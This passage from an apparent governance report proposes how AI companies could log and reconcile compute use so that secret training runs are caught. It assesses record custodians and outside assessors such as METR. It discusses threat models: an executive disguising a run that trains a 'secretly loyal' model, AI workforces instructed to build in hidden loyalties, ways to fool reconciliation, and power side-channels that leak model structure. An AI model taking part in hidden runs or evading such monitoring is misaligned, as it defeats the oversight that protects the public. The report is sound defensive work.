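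| Security team | Logins, access rights and firewall alerts | Moderate, since some members may have host access | High | A case may expose warnings it missed |
| Finance | Chip purchases, budgets, power and cloud bills | Good against engineers, weak against executives | Low for AI workloads | It may want costly chips to look well used |
| Internal audit | Whatever it asks for, if its charter allows | Good if it reports to the board | Moderate | The company employs it |
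| Cloud provider or landlord | Rented capacity, power and some network traffic | Good, unless the cheat works there | High for a cloud provider, lower for a landlord | The developer is a large customer and may be a rival |
| Electricity supplier | Total power at the site | Very good | Low for AI workloads | It wants to keep a large customer |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who can end the contract | Varies | It may want more work or continued access |
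| Government body | What the law makes companies report | Good against the company | Varies | Officials may want the information or the models themselves |

The infrastructure team must help collect the readings, but it should never hold the only copy. The security team is better suited to receive them each day and start an investigation. Anyone on the security team who also has host access should have no rights over the log.

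Finance is well placed to keep the chip inventory because it holds the invoices, but its monthly totals are too coarse to expose a small job. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the secret fine-tuning job in the earlier example would cost about $1,250, in a cluster whose monthly capacity costs $21.6 million.

Unlike the infrastructure team's records, an electricity supplier's records can't be altered by the developer's employees. But the supplier sees only total electricity use and, unlike the team, has no ledger of approved jobs to compare it with. It could help confirm that the developer had not falsified its main meter readings, or that a very large run took place.

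**Internal audit.** An internal audit department checks an organisation's controls and reports directly to the board, which makes it harder for executives to suppress a finding. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares in-house teams, outside firms and a mixture of both. In-house auditors can examine sensitive logs without sending them outside the company, but outsiders may distrust a company's audit of itself. An outside firm appears more independent, but it may also hope to sell consultancy to the company it audits. The paper favours a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists.

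Compute records suit this arrangement fairly well, because ordinary IT auditors already know how to test logging and access controls. But auditors typically review even high-risk areas only once a year, which is a poor fit for the secret fine-tuning job that lasts six and a half hours. Gomez and colleagues also discuss continuous auditing, in which software constantly tests controls. Hourly reconciliation would be one example. They caution that the auditing software needs oversight too, and that internal auditors often lack the skills to run it. A company that fills this gap by recruiting from its infrastructure team should temporarily bar the recruits from auditing systems they helped build.

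Auditors also need the readings, not just the written procedures. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. They say that if a company withholds its technical records, internal auditors should state openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

Many developers rent some of their chips from cloud providers, which already log customers' use for billing, managing capacity and checking that they deliver the service they promised (Heim et al., 2024). The paper, *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposes that providers keep such records so that investigators can trace who was responsible after an incident. Regulators could ask for high-level usage figures, while the details would stay confidential unless an enforcement case required them.

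Billing records alone would miss most of the misuse a lone employee might attempt. A developer that reserves 10,000 GPUs for a year may pay the same whether or not somebody secretly uses 64 of them at night, so the provider would also have to keep power or network readings. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell training from deployment with data they already collect, although the disguises described in earlier sections would make that harder.

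The provider's staff may also have host access to the rented servers. If one of them is running the hidden job, the developer, not the provider, should hold the evidence. A developer that owns its data centre has no provider to act as a second party. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover such companies too, so that a large firm can't escape them by calling its computing internal. But these companies would be keeping records on themselves, so somebody outside would still need to confirm them.

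No custodian in the table is both independent and able to see the machines in detail. A company could have its security team receive the readings, internal audit judge the discrepancies, and an outside party hold the hashes and the encrypted copy. The infrastructure team could then explain the evidence without controlling it.

### What outside access looks like

The closest recent example of deep outside access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not looking for off-books compute use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including training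 compute. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removals, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what is missing, but can't check its reasoning.

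METR disagreed with its host, Anthropic, despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian report, quotes the company's terms for a team of six METR researchers with employee-level access. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A similar agreement could let a developer redact evidence of a secret training run. Power and network records can reveal a model's size and structure,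 so they could easily count as information about its architecture.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under an earlier, looser arrangement that let any of them withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with companies and that this affected which redactions it challenged. A record custodian should not allow such withdrawals, because a company could leave just as its records became embarrassing.

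Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Those conditions would not exclude the social ties that worry Gyges, some of which METR has disclosed. For holding records, the power to revoke access seems the more serious problem. If a custodian altered a hash as a favor to the company, the mismatch would show, but the company could dismiss the custodian and stop sending hashes. A contract could require several months' notice before the records stop and a public statement when they do.

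OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Working on site does not make an assessor the custodian of the records. An assessor who arrives in August and asks for March's power readings has to rely on whoever has kept them since March.

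### When leaders approve the hidden run

The simplest form of reconciliation fails when the person running the hidden work also decides which jobs are approved. Suppose a chief executive orders 2,000 GPUs to train a secretly loyal model and has the job recorded in the ledger as capacity for customers. The GPU-hours used would still match the ledger, as they would with any false description of a job's purpose.

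Forethought recommends security that is robust even against senior executives, but concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It expects some safeguards, such as government oversight, to survive because no company leader can remove them alone. Keeping a copy of the records outside the company partly provides the same protection. An executive might be able to stop future records from going out but could not recall those already sent, and the interruption would be a warning sign.

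Outside custody also commits the executive to a description of the job that others can test. The custodian could check the "customer" job against the number of requests customers paid for, look in the switch records for the regular exchanges of a training run, or ask to re-run part of the job. To do this, the custodian needs the right to inspect jobs at random, including those with no discrepancy, because a job like this one would not trigger an alarm.

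The company can also make false approval harder. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wrote that governance of AI systems used inside the companies that build them "appears absent". They proposed a dedicated board to oversee such use, with rules on who may use the most capable systems and for what. If such a board had to countersign any large job that used unreleased weights, an executive would need to deceive or recruit its members too. The protection would be weak if the executive appointed all the members. Gomez and colleagues note a similar difficulty for auditors in founder-led companies.

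Staff may know the purpose of a run even when no instrument can reveal it. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Directors and officers must hear about the reports at least quarterly, except for anyone a report accuses. The channel may not cover a data-centre engineer who notices a strange job, but a company could open it to everyone with access to the cluster.

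Staff reports and records held outside the organization strengthen each other. An employee may be able to report only that a project used certain servers in March and that its declared purpose was false. The executive can deny this if there are no records, but a custodian who has them can open the entries for those servers and compare the traffic and loaded files with the declared purpose.

The protection that comes from employees reporting misuse could weaken as AI takes over more of the work. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive tells an AI workforce to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, and no human employee knows. Fewer people could then report misuse, so the machine records would matter more.

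A government can compel a company to keep sending records, which a private auditor usually can't. But giving a government all the records would be risky, because Forethought's warning also covers heads of state, and an official could cooperate with an executive. Dividing custody seems safer. For example, a private auditor could hold the encrypted copy while a public body holds the hashes.

### What the records could give away

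Companies have good reasons not to hand over detailed readings. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, 2021) describes how a $3 sensor on a GPU's power cable recovered the detailed structure and settings of the neural network it was running. The attack needed the signal from a single query and the size of the input, but not its contents. It works because a network calculates its layers one after another, and each kind of layer leaves its own pattern in the signal. In network traffic, the size of each gradient exchange also reveals roughly how many weights a model has.

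The risk depends heavily on how detailed the record is. Maia's method needs to follow changes within one pass through the neural network, and a power reading averaged over a minute blurs many passes together. That average is still enough to show that a supposedly idle server is busy. The company can therefore share coarse readings and keep rapidly sampled traces of electric current on its own premises, where an auditor can examine them when a case requires it. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to limit such access, including sealed workrooms and time-limited sessions. They give the example of OpenAI, which granted the safety organisation Apollo Research restricted access to its models' private reasoning.

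Thieves would also value the records. A job ledger shows which servers hold unreleased models, and a list of alarms shows which kinds of work the detectors miss. Outside custodians are targets as well. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Encrypting a copy and dividing the key limits what a thief could take from any one place. The company should store its alarm thresholds separately from the readings.

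Employees may also object, because a ledger of who ran what and when could be used to measure how hard they work, and a log of prompts may contain private messages. Heim and colleagues observe that European privacy law protects data about individuals more strictly than data about companies. A company could replace names with codes in the copy it shares, release the names only in a formal investigation, and forbid managers to use the records for appraisals. Codes offer limited protection in a small team, where colleagues can guess who ran a job from the time it ran.

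Hashes and minute-by-minute readings are cheap to store, but the staff who judge the discrepancies and maintain the system cost more. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work, for a single assessment of a different question. High-speed recordings of the electrical current drawn by every chip would be far more expensive to store, so a company would probably keep them only for selected servers.

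The company can choose how much to send outside:

| What the outside party receives | What it can establish | What it learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly hashes | Whether someone changed the records later | Almost nothing | No help if the company destroys the records |
| Alarms only | That the company's monitor found a discrepancy | Very little | Silence may mean that the monitor is off |
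| Daily residual in GPU-hours | How much use is unexplained | The rough scale of faults and maintenance | Someone could falsify the calculation |
| Encrypted copy with a divided key | Everything in the records, once the keyholders agree | Nothing before then | Keyholders may refuse or collude |
| Readable copy | Everything in the records | Model sizes, schedules and staff activity | Leaks and theft |

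Alarms and daily totals are the least revealing information a company could usefully share with an outsider, but the outsider has to trust whoever calculates them. The company could run the comparison in a confidential virtual machine, using a program that both sides have reviewed, and attach an attestation report to each result. The program should send a result every day, even when it finds nothing. Unannounced test jobs would show whether the total rises when it should. None of this helps if a leader has approved the hidden run, so even a company that normally shares only totals should give the outsider the right to open a random sample of the records.

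### What the law and company policies require

Current rules address several parts of this problem, but none requires anyone to compare compute use with approved jobs. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and how they protect unreleased weights from insiders. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

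New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective January 2027, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It doesn't require reconciliation either. The deadline does little to expose hidden work, because the 72 hours start only when the company becomes aware that something has happened.

In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice that explains how to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code's eighth commitment requires a company to make someone responsible for assessing how it manages the most serious risks, and to report the results to its board. The code also covers insider threats. The Act itself requires developers to document the computation and energy used to train models on the European market. These are totals for known models, so a developer could report them accurately and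 leave thousands of other GPU-hours unexplained. Neither the code nor the Act requires developers to reconcile all their compute use with approved jobs.

Some data centres in the EU must also report their annual energy use. At a site that draws 14 megawatts, the secret fine-tuning job would account for about 0.0005 per cent of the yearly total.

Lawyers might find broader duties in existing legal texts. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted or proposed US and EU laws and found that "deploy" could often include use inside the company. A duty to assess internal deployment would still begin with the systems a company knows it has deployed. Heim and colleagues wrote their proposals for cloud providers partly with a US executive order in mind, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

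Company practice goes further than the law in some respects. Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic, and it did the same at OpenAI with Redwood Research. It found new weaknesses at both companies. Those systems monitor what approved agents do, which is a different task from accounting for every chip. No leading developer appears to have published a policy that requires such accounting or names an outside party to hold the records.
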